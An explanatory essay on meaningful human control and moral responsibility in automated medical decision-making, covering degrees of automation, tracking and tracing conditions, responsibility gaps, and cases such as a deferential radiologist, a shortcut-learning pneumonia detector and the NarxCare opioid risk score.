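# Meaningful Human Control, Responsibility and Permissible Use in Automated Medical Decision-Making

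## Automated medical decisions and the two questions they raise

Automated medical decision-making is the use of computer systems to recommend or make decisions about diagnosis, treatment, triage (sorting patients by urgency) or access to care. Many of these systems learn from past cases. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, describe how Google's engineers trained one to read mammograms. The engineers gave it 91,000 images from women whose diagnoses doctors already knew, and it adjusted its internal weights to capture the link between image and diagnosis. They could then measure how often it was right on new images, but they could not explain why it labelled a particular image cancerous, so people call such a system a black box.

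Philosophers and clinicians disagree about who is responsible when an automated system contributes to harm, and about when a hospital may use one. Much of the disagreement depends on how much of the decision remains with a person.

### Three degrees of automation

At the lowest degree of automation, the system advises and a clinician decides. In radiology, for example, detection software marks suspicious areas on a scan, and the radiologist works out what they are. Such tools can help, but Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, remarks in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that they can also slow radiologists down, because radiologists must check whether each detection is real.

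At the next degree, the system decides, subject to a person's approval. Utah is running a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. State and federal law do not strictly allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal drug regulator signalled that it would not step in, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Physicians check the output for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports. The sample is small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own. In the second phase, the company plans to check only a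 tenth of cases, so most renewals would go out without a physician's review.

That would be the highest degree, at which the system decides alone. In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara obtained an EU safety certification for breast screening software that can close a case without a radiologist. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* calls the certification the first of its kind. Vara complains that people in the field use the word "autonomous" loosely, and its own system is autonomous only within limits. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, the software may report an exam alone if it classes the exam as clearly normal, while at least one radiologist still reads every other exam. Vara estimates that about 97% of screening mammograms turn out normal, so the software could still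 report many exams alone.

These degrees describe who has the formal power to decide but give little information about how people use that power. A radiologist who examines every mark on the scan and one who has learnt to go along with the software both work with a system that only advises.

### The deferential radiologist

Lang and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a radiologist defers to an AI system. The radiologist studies a patient's X-ray and relevant health information and suspects that the patient's tumour is malignant. The hospital's AI system, which has been proven less biased than the radiologist and more accurate at diagnosing malignancy, classifies the tumour as benign with high confidence. The radiologist knows that the system is more likely to be right than he is, and he may have disagreed with it several times before and been wrong. He accepts its result and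 does not recommend a biopsy, which would have tested a sample of the tissue. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies because diagnosis and treatment come too late. If the radiologist had not used the system, he would have stood by his own conclusion.

Lang and colleagues concede that the case is simpler than most clinical practice, where committees and review boards often share the decisions that carry the highest risk. The case is still useful because carelessness would not explain any difficulty in placing blame. The radiologist was neither lazy nor ignorant of the system's record, and he followed what was statistically the better source.

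### What "responsible" can mean

The question of whether the radiologist was responsible for the death includes several others, one of which is whether he helped to cause it. He did, because the doubt about the tumour would have remained if he had not deferred to the system. But the people who trained the system and the hospital that bought it also contributed, so causation alone does not single out any one of them.

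To be culpable is to be fairly open to blame, so a person can cause harm, and even act wrongly, without being culpable if they have a good excuse. Lang and colleagues hold that the radiologist is not to blame for the system's error, although he still has the ordinary duties of a doctor who works with such a tool. A critic could reply that he should have sought another opinion or ordered the biopsy just in case. The fact that he caused the delay does not settle this dispute about culpability.

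Even a doctor who is not to blame may be answerable to the family, in the sense of owing them an explanation and sometimes an apology. Lang and colleagues draft an apology for the radiologist, in which he admits that he relied on a technology that rarely errs and gave the patient a false sense of security, and says he is sorry to have failed in his charge. Because the system is a black box, he can tell the family why he trusted it but not why it classed this tumour as benign.

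Blame and apology concern what has already happened. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to bring something about or to prevent it, and it exists before anything has gone wrong. The radiologist had a duty to protect his patient from a missed cancer. The hospital and the developer had duties of their own, such as finding out where the system tends to fail. Someone may neglect such a duty and, by luck, harm no one, or fulfil it and still lose a patient.

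Finally, legal liability is what a court can impose. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) point out in *Artificial intelligence in health care* that legal liability and moral responsibility can each exist without the other. For example, a legal system could make a hospital compensate the family without finding anyone at fault.

Philosophers have sorted these meanings in different ways. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of the word in 1968: the responsibility that comes with a role, causal responsibility, the capacity to be responsible at all, and liability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, revised that list for automated systems. Their four kinds are:

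- culpability, which they define as blameworthiness for wrongdoing, based on intention, knowledge or control;
- moral accountability, the duty to explain one's reasons and actions to other people, which is close to answerability as described above;
- public accountability, the duty of public agents to explain their conduct to a public forum, which would apply if a state health service ran the radiologist's department;
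- active responsibility, the duty to promote socially shared goals and values, which includes preventing harm and so looks forward.

Habli and colleagues use "moral accountability" to mean moral responsibility as a whole, whereas Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use it for only one part of moral responsibility.

The list matters because of what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a situation in which blame or another form of responsibility seems called for but no person can fairly bear it. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias had identified a gap in culpability, and that the other three kinds of responsibility can have their own gaps, with different causes. Gaps can also arise without learning machines. Large bureaucracies and companies have long produced harms to which many people contributed and for which no single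 person was clearly to blame. The radiologist's case may well involve a gap in culpability but not in answerability, since he can explain himself to the family whether or not they would be justified in blaming him.

### Control and knowledge

Most accounts of moral responsibility set two conditions, which Habli and colleagues trace back to Aristotle. The control condition requires that the person had control over the decision or action. The knowledge (or epistemic) condition requires that the person sufficiently understood the action and its likely consequences. A person who loses control through recklessness, or stays ignorant through negligence, does not escape responsibility. For example, a radiologist who had never looked up the system's error rate could not use his ignorance of it as an excuse.

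What these conditions establish depends on whether they are necessary or sufficient. A necessary condition must hold for something to be the case, and a sufficient condition guarantees it. Infection with the tuberculosis bacterium is necessary for tuberculosis but not sufficient, because most people who carry the bacterium never fall ill. Having tuberculosis is sufficient for having been infected. Lang and colleagues treat causing an outcome as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. They treat control and knowledge as each necessary and, together, sufficient, though they note that other philosophers add further conditions, such as intention or the ability to have done otherwise.

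Whether the radiologist met the two conditions depends on which decision is meant. He freely chose not to recommend a biopsy, and he knew the risk. Habli and colleagues accept that a clinician who makes the final decision meets both conditions for that decision, but they call this only half of the picture. Their example is the AI Clinician, an experimental system from Imperial College London for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It uses 48 features from the patient's electronic record to recommend doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure, for four hours at a time. The doctor may refuse the recommendation but cannot change how the system reaches it. The electronic record also leaves out some of what the doctor can see, so the system might recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly waterlogged.

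In their view, calling such a system advisory does not ensure responsibility. Doctors can form their own opinion each time, in which case the system adds little, or they can accept its advice blindly, which weakens both their control and their knowledge. The radiologist did something in between. He formed his own opinion, then set it aside because of the system's record. He had grounds for trusting the system in general but none for judging whether it was right about this tumour.

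### How "meaningful human control" reached medicine

"Meaningful human control", the phrase now most often used for the kind of control that would ground responsibility, comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. The British government had promised in Parliament that weapons would always be under human control, while a Ministry of Defence note held that an unmanned aircraft firing on the basis of its own sensors could be lawful. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, objected that a human always sets some parameters of a mission, and that this is not enough. The group called for meaningful human control over each individual attack. Under its proposal, the operator must have adequate information, including why the system has proposed a given target, must start the attack by a positive action, and must be accountable for the outcome. A briefing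 by Article 36 (2015) added that control has to be more than pressing a button when a computer gives the signal. People soon began using the phrase without "over each individual attack", and UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, warned that they were not making clear whether they meant control over a weapon, its critical functions or an attack.

By 2018 the term "meaningful human control" had appeared in a European Parliament resolution on autonomous weapons, as Hille, Hummel and Braun recount in *Outgrowing the infancy?*. Philosophers had also begun to define it more strictly. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for such control, tracking and tracing, and hoped to extend their account from weapons to autonomous systems in general. Medical writers adopted the phrase more readily than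 the theory. In *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023) found 42 health-related documents that used the phrase, all published between 2016 and 2021. Of these, 28 gave it no more than a paragraph or two, and only eight mentioned tracking or tracing. The term is still in use. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (2026) argues that such control depends partly on whether what patients and clinicians know is given proper consideration.

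The radiologist's control appears to meet only part of Article 36's list. The decision was his own positive act, but he had no information on why the system classed the tumour as benign. That information is the medical counterpart of knowing why a weapon has proposed a target.

### The two questions

One question is whether people must have had meaningful control over a system for anyone to be responsible for the outcome. In the radiologist's case, this question concerns one death and the people connected with it. He could have overruled the system, but he could not tell when it was wrong. If that power was too limited to count as meaningful control, we need to explain whether he is free only of blame or also of the duty to apologise, and whether the same is true of the hospital or the developer.

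A further question is whether having such control makes it permissible, meaning morally acceptable, to use the system on these patients in this place. The hospital faces this question before the patient arrives. The answer depends partly on how often the system misses malignant tumours in patients like this one, what else the hospital could offer them, and whether they would accept having their scans read this way. With a full explanation of every result and ample time to weigh it, the radiologist would have had far better control, but the hospital would still have had to find out whether the system was good enough for its patients.

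## What makes human control meaningful

Defining meaningful human control as the kind that can ground moral responsibility explains its purpose but doesn't help a hospital recognise it. The definition may also make it trivially true that responsibility requires such control. The most influential account of what this control consists of begins with the more familiar control people have over their own actions.

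### Guidance control

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza use the term "guidance control" for the kind of control that moral responsibility requires. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, explains it with two drives. On the first, he turns his car to the right and could have turned it to the left. On the second, he makes the same turn, but the steering has a fault he does not know about, and the car would have gone right even if he had tried to go left. He never tries, so the fault does not affect what happens. He has guidance control on both drives because he steers the car where he means it to go. He also has regulative control, the power to make things go differently, but only on the first drive. Fischer argues that moral responsibility does not require regulative control.

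People who ask for human control often mean something like regulative control, such as a button that lets a doctor overrule the software. If Fischer is right, the doctor's responsibility depends on how the decision actually came about, not on whether there was such a button.

In *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (2012, first published in 1998), Fischer and Ravizza's first approximation is that a person has guidance control of an action if it comes from "the agent's own, weakly reasons-responsive mechanism". They use "mechanism" to mean the way someone came to act, such as ordinary deliberation, a phobia or hypnosis. To test whether a mechanism responds to reasons, we hold it fixed and ask what the person would do if there were strong reasons to act differently. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may recognise a reason to leave the house, such as a stranger in the street who needs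 help, but be unable to act on it. The finished theory requires "moderate" responsiveness, which means that the person must recognise relevant reasons in many circumstances but has to act on them only in some.

The mechanism that produces a person's decisions must be her own as well as responsive to reasons, because a scientist who secretly stimulated her brain could make her respond to reasons very well. The mechanism becomes her own when she sees that her decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for those effects, and bases both views on the evidence. For example, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that she has chosen a random method, so she cannot blame the coin for the result.

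### Tracking

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this account by treating an automated system as part of the mechanism through which people act, so that the mechanism includes the software, its operators and the interface between them. Fischer and Ravizza's theory suits this purpose because it does not base responsibility on a special power that only humans have. Handing part of a decision to a machine therefore does not by itself remove responsibility.

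Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven restate responsiveness to reasons as "tracking", a term from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. According to Nozick, a person S knows a proposition P if four conditions hold:

1. P is true.
2. S believes that P.
3. If P were not true, S would not believe that P.
4. If P were true, S would believe that P.

Suppose a television viewer is watching Federer lead Nadal in a Wimbledon final and goes to make coffee. Rain stops the match, and the broadcaster shows the previous year's final, in which Federer beat Nadal. The viewer comes back, sees Federer serving for the match, switches off and concludes that he is this year's champion. Federer does later win. The viewer's belief is true and well grounded, but she would have held it even if Federer had lost, so the third condition fails and she does not know that he won.

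The same conditionals apply to a machine that reports whether something is true. If children were at the target of an attack, the system would have to report them, and if there were none, it would have to report none. A good track record does not show that these conditionals hold, because they also cover situations that have not yet come up.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier from a 2016 paper by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin. The classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs, and it labelled new photographs correctly. But it was responding to snow, which was in most of the training images of wolves and not in those of huskies. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. To track the right property, it would have to label both animals correctly across a wide variety of backgrounds, including ones absent from its training images.

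The tracking condition requires a system to respond both to the facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) calls these two requirements world-tracking and reason-tracking. A system can meet one without the other. For example, software might detect sepsis reliably and still recommend the same aggressive treatment for a patient who has asked only to be kept comfortable.

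### Tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn Fischer and Ravizza's ownership requirement into the tracing condition. Philosophers use tracing to explain why people who lack control when they act can still be responsible because of something they did earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, yet he is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, that person would be responsible instead.

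With automated systems, several people usually make the earlier choices. A pilot whose aircraft has a collision avoidance system should check before the flight whether the system will let her do what she ought to do. If she skips this check and then cannot avoid a collision, she may be responsible for it. But she also has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them neglected their work, responsibility may trace back to that person. Designers also have a duty not to make the pilot's check impossible or needlessly hard.

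Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

### A scan reader that learned the scanner

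A medical example shows how the two conditions work. Suppose a hospital has two X-ray machines, a fixed one in the radiology department and a portable one for patients who are too ill to move. A developer uses 1,000 of the hospital's images to train software to detect pneumonia. Pneumonia is present in 450 of the 500 images from the portable machine, but in only 50 of the 500 from the fixed one. The machines leave slightly different traces in their images, and the software learns to tell these traces apart. It labels every portable image as pneumonia and every fixed image as clear, so it is right about 900 of the 1,000 images. It would do about as well on new images from this hospital, as long as staff kept using the machines in the same way.

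The software fails Nozick's conditionals. It would report pneumonia in a patient on the portable machine even if the patient did not have it, and it would miss pneumonia in a patient on the fixed machine. If the fixed machine broke down and everyone had to use the portable one, the software would report pneumonia in every patient. If half of them had it, accuracy would fall from 90% to 50%.

The software fails to track the disease, so it fails to track the radiologist's reason for treating anyone. But the whole system includes the radiologist, and treatment may still depend on the disease if she reads each image before she looks at the software's result and acts on what she finds. If she defers to the software, as the radiologist with the tumour patient did, treatment depends on the scanner instead.

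Tracing depends on what people understand. Suppose an engineer discovers the shortcut but assumes that doctors will catch the errors and are responsible for them. The radiologist accepts that she is answerable for missed cases, but she believes the software recognises pneumonia. Neither meets both requirements, so tracing fails if no one else does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders, which they think arguably leaves a responsibility gap.

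The hospital could repair each failure separately. The developer could restore tracking by retraining the software on images in which the type of machine gives no clue to the disease. The hospital could also change the software's surroundings by using it only with the fixed machine. If the developer trained it only on images from that machine, the type of machine would never vary and could not serve as a clue. The hospital could restore tracing by teaching the radiologist where the software fails. Someone would then both know the software's limits and expect to answer for its use, although the software would be no more accurate.

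### What the conditions leave open

Now suppose that the head of imaging knows about the shortcut and knows that patients could fairly blame her, but keeps using the software because it is cheap. Tracing holds, since she meets both requirements. Whether tracking holds depends on whose reasons count, because the system's behavior fits her reasons but not the patients'.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that their definition does not settle whose reasons a system should track, except that they must be human reasons. They conclude that when a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, the weapon satisfies both conditions, because it responds to her reasons, even though they are bad. By the same reasoning, the head of imaging has meaningful control of the scan reader and is to blame for the harm it does. This is a sensible verdict on her responsibility,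 but it means that a system can be under meaningful control and still be a bad one to use. Someone could object that her reasons are not the relevant ones in a hospital. The word "relevant" leaves room for this objection, but defending it requires a moral view about what hospitals are for.

The definition is just as open about who has to understand the system. One suitable person is enough, and this could be an engineer whom neither the doctor nor the patient ever meets. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) gives the same reading, in which the account is meant for systems that involve many people and control exists as long as some of them meet the conditions. The scan reader can therefore be under meaningful human control without the radiologist controlling it. In *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, Pozzi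 and Santoni de Sio reject this standard for medicine. They argue that physicians in particular must have control, and that it is not enough to trace responsibility to, say, a lawmaker, who cannot account for what happens between a doctor, a patient and a machine. This narrows the earlier definition, which Santoni de Sio also co-wrote.

Both conditions also come in degrees. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond correctly often enough to meet a reasonable threshold, not every time. That threshold may be higher for a robot that has to notice a patient's distress than for one that serves customers in a shop. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* likewise requires a system to represent the facts "accurately enough for the task". Researchers on partly automated cars also treat control as a matter of degree. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*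 (2026) combines questionnaires with measurements of behaviour to assess the extent to which drivers experience meaningful control.

Setting a threshold for tracking means deciding which errors to accept. A pneumonia detector that tracked the disease imperfectly might miss one case in ten or one in a hundred, and the definition doesn't specify which rate is good enough for a hospital. It is also unclear how much understanding is required. An engineer who could have tested the software on another hospital's images, but never did, was arguably "in a position to understand" its limits. Yet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also write that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes, which is a much stricter condition.

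### Which reasons a system should track

Veluwenkamp argued in 2022 that tracking concerns normative reasons, which really count in favour of an action, rather than motivating reasons, on which someone in fact acts. A radiologist who wants to get home may have a motivating reason to call the last ten scans normal, but a shadow on one of them is a normative reason to look again. Veluwenkamp's argument draws on the idea of guidance control. A person with an overwhelming addiction always has motives for taking the drug, but she can't act on the good reasons she has to stop. If this is why she lacks control, then control consists in responding to good reasons, and the same should be true of a system.

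Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that a system should sometimes serve people whose reasons are bad. Suppose a gambling addict tells his automated car to take him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it is not clear that the car should refuse. Similarly, a patient may refuse a useful treatment for reasons the doctor finds poor. Veluwenkamp's view can accommodate many such medical cases, though, because a competent patient's refusal is itself a normative reason not to treat.

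Veluwenkamp identified a different problem with tracking, which *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve. Some moral theories hold that everyone has a reason to bring about whatever makes the world better. On such a theory, the radiologist, the engineer and the hospital manager all have the same reason to want a correct diagnosis. A system that tracks this reason does not track any particular person's reason, so tracking cannot help identify who is responsible. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracing alone for that purpose.

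Baum and colleagues answer that many reasons belong to people because of their roles. They write about AI agents that carry out long tasks unsupervised, such as one that handles the correspondence of a woman who leads a research group. As a supervisor, she has a reason to make time for her students that a stranger does not have. Similarly, a radiologist has a reason to examine a patient's scan because it is her job to read it. Baum and colleagues accept that their answer covers only cases in which someone has such a role. Hospitals define roles closely, so the answer should suit medicine fairly well, but it does not resolve conflicts between roles. For example, a radiologist who also runs the department has reason both to study every scan at length and to shorten the waiting list.

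The research leader's case also shows why the time scale of the reasons matters. The agent declines a series of student requests, each time because the slot is taken or the request came late. Every refusal is defensible, but together they defeat her commitment to teaching. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call reasons close to a single action proximal, and broader plans and values distal. Medical software could fail in the same way by recommending one justified test after another to an elderly patient whose main wish was to stay out of hospital.

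### When reasons do not settle what to do

Kozlovski is mainly concerned with decisions in which weighing all the reasons shows neither that one option is better nor that the options are equally good. He calls this reasons underdetermination. One of his examples is the choice between an operation that prolongs life but causes severe pain and a shorter life without pain. More information or computing power would not reveal a best option, because the reasons do not single one out.

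Such cases make it hard to say what tracking requires. Restricting a system to normative reasons does not help, because the reasons that fail to settle the choice are often normative. Excluding some reasons in advance leaves the same problem among the rest. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest ordering reasons on a scale from proximal to distal, with rules about which takes priority. A numerical scale could always settle the choice, but Kozlovski objects that it would require inventing a common unit for things that have none, such as pain and length of life.

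He then considers a system that recommends giving an organ to patient A instead of patient B, when the reasons would have supported either choice. The doctor has to answer for the decision, but if the system cites A's age, this explains only what counted in A's favour, not why A came before B, who had other points in his favour. The designers could have the system make no recommendation in such cases, but if the cases are common, the system would be much less useful. Or they could build in a way of choosing between the patients, but the doctor would then need to know what trade-offs it contains. Kozlovski leaves the solution to later research.

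His argument is a bigger problem for answerability than for tracking. A system that rules out the clearly worse candidates and then picks one of the rest still responds to the reasons there are, and Fischer and Ravizza do not require a responsible person to find a single best option. But the patient who did not get the organ may still ask why, and a doctor who knows only that either choice was reasonable cannot fully answer.

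### Reasons that never reach the system

A system cannot respond to reasons that no one has made available to it. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio develop this point with NarxCare, software in the United States that scores patients' risk of opioid addiction or misuse. The calculation is partly secret, but critics report that it uses factors such as a criminal record, a history of sexual assault, and long journeys to a doctor or pharmacy. A long journey may mean that a patient is collecting prescriptions from several doctors, or only that they live in the countryside. In one study Pozzi and Santoni de Sio cite, a fifth of the patients flagged for seeking out several doctors and pharmacies had a cancer diagnosis.

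In another case, a hospital discharged a woman because her score was high. She had endometriosis, a painful disease in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows outside it. It later emerged that her record included medication for her pet. She had no chance to tell the staff what they needed to know. Both halves of tracking failed, because the score misrepresented the facts and the decision was unaffected by her pain, which was a reason to treat her.

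Pozzi and Santoni de Sio call this a form of epistemic injustice, meaning that people wrong someone as a source of knowledge, for example by giving her word less credit than it deserves. They describe three ways in which it can keep patients' reasons out of a system:

- Staff may treat patients as sources of data and not ask for their own account.
- Patients whom staff have repeatedly disbelieved may lose the confidence to contribute.
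- Patients may hold back what they could say because they expect no one to take it seriously.

In earlier studies, clinicians reported ending the conversation or declining to prescribe when they saw a worrying score. There is less direct evidence that patients then lose confidence or censor themselves. This is plausible, but Pozzi and Santoni de Sio mostly infer it from other settings.

Clinicians can lose influence over decisions as well. NarxCare only advises, so the decision is formally the doctor's, but she risks legal liability and even her licence if she prescribes opioids against a high score. She may therefore follow a score that she knows is wrong about her patient. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio allow that the problem varies with the task, and that patients' own accounts may matter less in radiology than in the treatment of pain. The pneumonia detector could then satisfy tracking with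 little input from patients, while a system like NarxCare could not.

### How medical writers have used the term

These debates have had little effect on medical writing, at least in the years that Hille and colleagues reviewed. They searched five databases for health-related texts published up to 27 September 2021 that used the phrase "meaningful human control", and found 583 records. After they removed duplicates, inaccessible texts and texts in languages other than English and German, 398 remained, of which 39 dealt with health and used the phrase. They also checked 84 ethics guidelines from an earlier review and kept three. After removing one duplicate, they report a final set of 42 records, although these figures give 41.

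They then marked all 168 passages on meaningful human control and sorted each one under nine headings, such as the purpose of control, its conditions and who exercises it. If a passage gave no information under a heading, they coded it as "unspecified". Each heading had between 103 and 161 unspecified passages. For example, 124 passages gave no purpose for meaningful human control, and 146 did not make clear whether it concerned past, present or future events. Even so, 59 passages supported it as a guiding principle, and only six criticised it.

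Tracking and tracing were among the conditions that writers named most often, with 12 and 17 passages, but these passages came from only eight records. Some of the writers who mentioned tracing left out the requirement that someone understand the system. The review cannot show whether medical writers have become more precise since 2021. Hille and colleagues propose asking separately who enables, exercises and evaluates control.

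The passages that identified who was in control named clinicians in 25 cases, patients in five and designers in four. Medical writers thus tend to assume that the person in control is the one treating the patient, though Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition does not require this.

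## The case that responsibility requires meaningful human control

Medical writers tend to assume that the clinician is in control, which would also make her the obvious person to blame when something goes wrong. The main argument for requiring meaningful human control is that such blame can be unfair. A nurse who injects a drug from a sealed vial is not to blame if the factory filled it with the wrong substance, because she could not have known about the mistake or prevented it. Blame can damage people's reputations and lose them their jobs, so it is unfair to impose it on someone who had no chance to avoid it. The most modest form of this principle excuses only people who could neither foresee nor influence a harm, and it is hard to deny.

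Automation makes such unfairness more likely. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way the person nearest to a system takes the blame for failures that the wider organisation caused, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The risk is greatest where human approval is little more than a formality, as it would be for a doctor with a few seconds to approve each of a system's recommendations.

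### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, turned the principle into an argument about machines that learn. He begins with ordinary devices, where responsibility follows control. The manufacturer gives the operator control by explaining in the instructions what the device will do. An operator who burns her house down with a candle is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles are not normally expected to explode. Sometimes nobody has enough control, as when a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. In that case nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost.

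The argument about learning machines can be set out in five steps:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. Learning machines act on rules that they have acquired from data or experience, so neither their makers nor their operators can predict or prevent particular actions.
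3. For a growing class of machine actions, therefore, nobody has enough control for it to be fair to hold them responsible.
4. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.
5. Society therefore faces a responsibility gap.

In the second step, control is a matter of degree. A programmer who writes every instruction can inspect the program and correct it. The makers of a black box can find out what it has learned only by testing it. Software that keeps learning while in use is even harder to control, because it learns by trial and error and some of its trials will be mistakes.

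Lang and colleagues restate the argument with the stronger premise that people can be responsible for an AI system's actions if *and only if* they can sufficiently control and predict it. The argument requires only that such control and prediction be necessary for responsibility. The claim that they are also enough for responsibility is separate and more doubtful.

How much control is enough is also open to dispute. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents and observes that their users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over them. But nobody has complete control over a dog or a surgical wound either, and we still blame careless owners and surgeons. Matthias's conclusion requires showing that people lack *sufficient* control.

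### The lung cancer example

Matthias's medical example is software that learned to identify cancer cells in microscope images of lung tissue. It is for places without an experienced pathologist, such as poor rural areas. Its developers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer but took much less care to avoid false alarms, which can cause patients serious financial, practical and emotional trouble. Matthias asks who is responsible for a false alarm. An expert could check every result and accept responsibility for it, but a clinic that had such an expert would not need the software. The programmer did the best he could by shifting the errors towards the less dangerous kind. Matthias concludes that holding the programmer responsible would be unjust, as long as people knew the software's limitations beforehand.

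Suppose the clinic tests 1,000 people, of whom 100 have cancer. At one setting, the software misses ten cancers and raises 20 false alarms. At a more cautious setting, it misses one cancer and raises 90 false alarms. A programmer who chooses the cautious setting accepts 70 more false alarms to find nine more cancers. He can predict roughly how many patients will get a false alarm, though not which ones. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge because it does not guarantee that the machine will make no errors.

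A simpler explanation of why the programmer is not to blame is that he made the right choice. As Baum and colleagues explain, a justification shows that conduct was not wrong, whereas an excuse shows that blame would be unfair even though the conduct was wrong. Lack of control is an excuse, but the programmer has a justification, which rests on a choice he did control. The example therefore does little to support the claim that people escape responsibility when they lose control. A better example would be software that kept learning at the clinic and developed a fault nobody could have anticipated.

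A responsibility gap requires more than the absence of anyone to blame. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) gives the example of a storm that destroys a house. If people took every reasonable precaution, there is no gap, because it would be unreasonable to expect anyone to bear responsibility. Some philosophers, including Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that machines create responsibility gaps at all. Even if they are right, Matthias could still be right that responsibility requires control.

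### Sepsis treatment

Habli and colleagues apply the argument to the AI Clinician, an experimental system for treating sepsis, which they say weakens both control and knowledge.

Control weakens because doctors and developers cannot specify in advance everything the system should take into account. New treatments and new infections appear, and patients arrive having received different care. The software may also interpret data differently from a doctor. For example, a doctor might ignore a wildly abnormal blood result because someone could have made a mistake with the sample, while the software might treat it as real. The AI Clinician also bases each recommendation on the patient's current state and ignores earlier states, so it could recommend sudden changes in drug doses that go against usual practice. Human doctors tend to do the opposite and leave a treatment unchanged when the patient's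 condition has changed, though Habli and colleagues note that it is unclear whether this is always harmful.

The doctor's knowledge is weakened partly because the system is opaque and partly because doctors have not settled how best to treat sepsis. They use different approaches, and best practice changes over time. A doctor who disagrees with the system may therefore have no agreed standard for deciding which of them is right.

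The system's safety engineers face similar problems. They normally write a safety case, a document that argues from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use. But the software changes how the ward works, which can make the document's assumptions out of date. The engineers then struggle to estimate and reduce the risk to patients. Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody involved "robustly" meets the traditional conditions of responsibility for the system's decisions.

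Someone who does not "robustly" control a decision can still have some control over it. A doctor who sees that a patient has too much fluid can refuse to give more. If responsibility comes in degrees, the sepsis case supports reduced blame better than no blame. Habli seems to accept that responsibility comes in degrees in the University of York's *How AI might be throwing moral responsibility in healthcare off balance* (2020), where he writes that we must decide how large a responsibility gap is acceptable. The sepsis case was also hypothetical at the time, since the developers had tested the AI Clinician only on past records and no one had followed its advice.

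Habli and colleagues also propose that we update our idea of moral responsibility, so it is unclear whether their work supports Matthias. If nobody robustly meets the traditional conditions, that could mean either that nobody is fully responsible or that the conditions are too strict.

### Three claims about who must have control

People who say that responsibility requires meaningful human control may have any of three claims in mind:

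- **The clinician claim:** nobody is responsible for the outcome unless the treating clinician had control.
- **The system claim:** nobody is responsible unless someone, who need not be the clinician, had meaningful control of the system, so that both tracking and tracing held.
- **The minimal claim:** nobody is responsible unless someone had some relevant control at some time, for example over whether to test the system.

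The deferential radiologist controlled whether to recommend a biopsy, but not how the system classified the tumour. He cannot be to blame for the classification unless he had some control over it. But suppose an engineer had known that the system missed tumours like this one and had hidden the fact. If the clinician claim concerns the classification, it absurdly implies that the engineer would not be responsible either, because the radiologist lacked control.

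The system claim does better, but it also has a problem. Some critics think the radiologist should have ordered the biopsy just in case. Suppose they are right, and that the software had been responding to the type of scanner, as the pneumonia detector did. Tracking would then fail, and nobody would have meaningful control of the system. Yet the complaint against the radiologist would be as strong as before, because it concerns a choice that was his to make. If Lang and colleagues are right that he is not to blame, his case does not count against the system claim. It does not count against the minimal claim whether or not he is to blame, because he, the hospital and the developer all made choices that affected the outcome.

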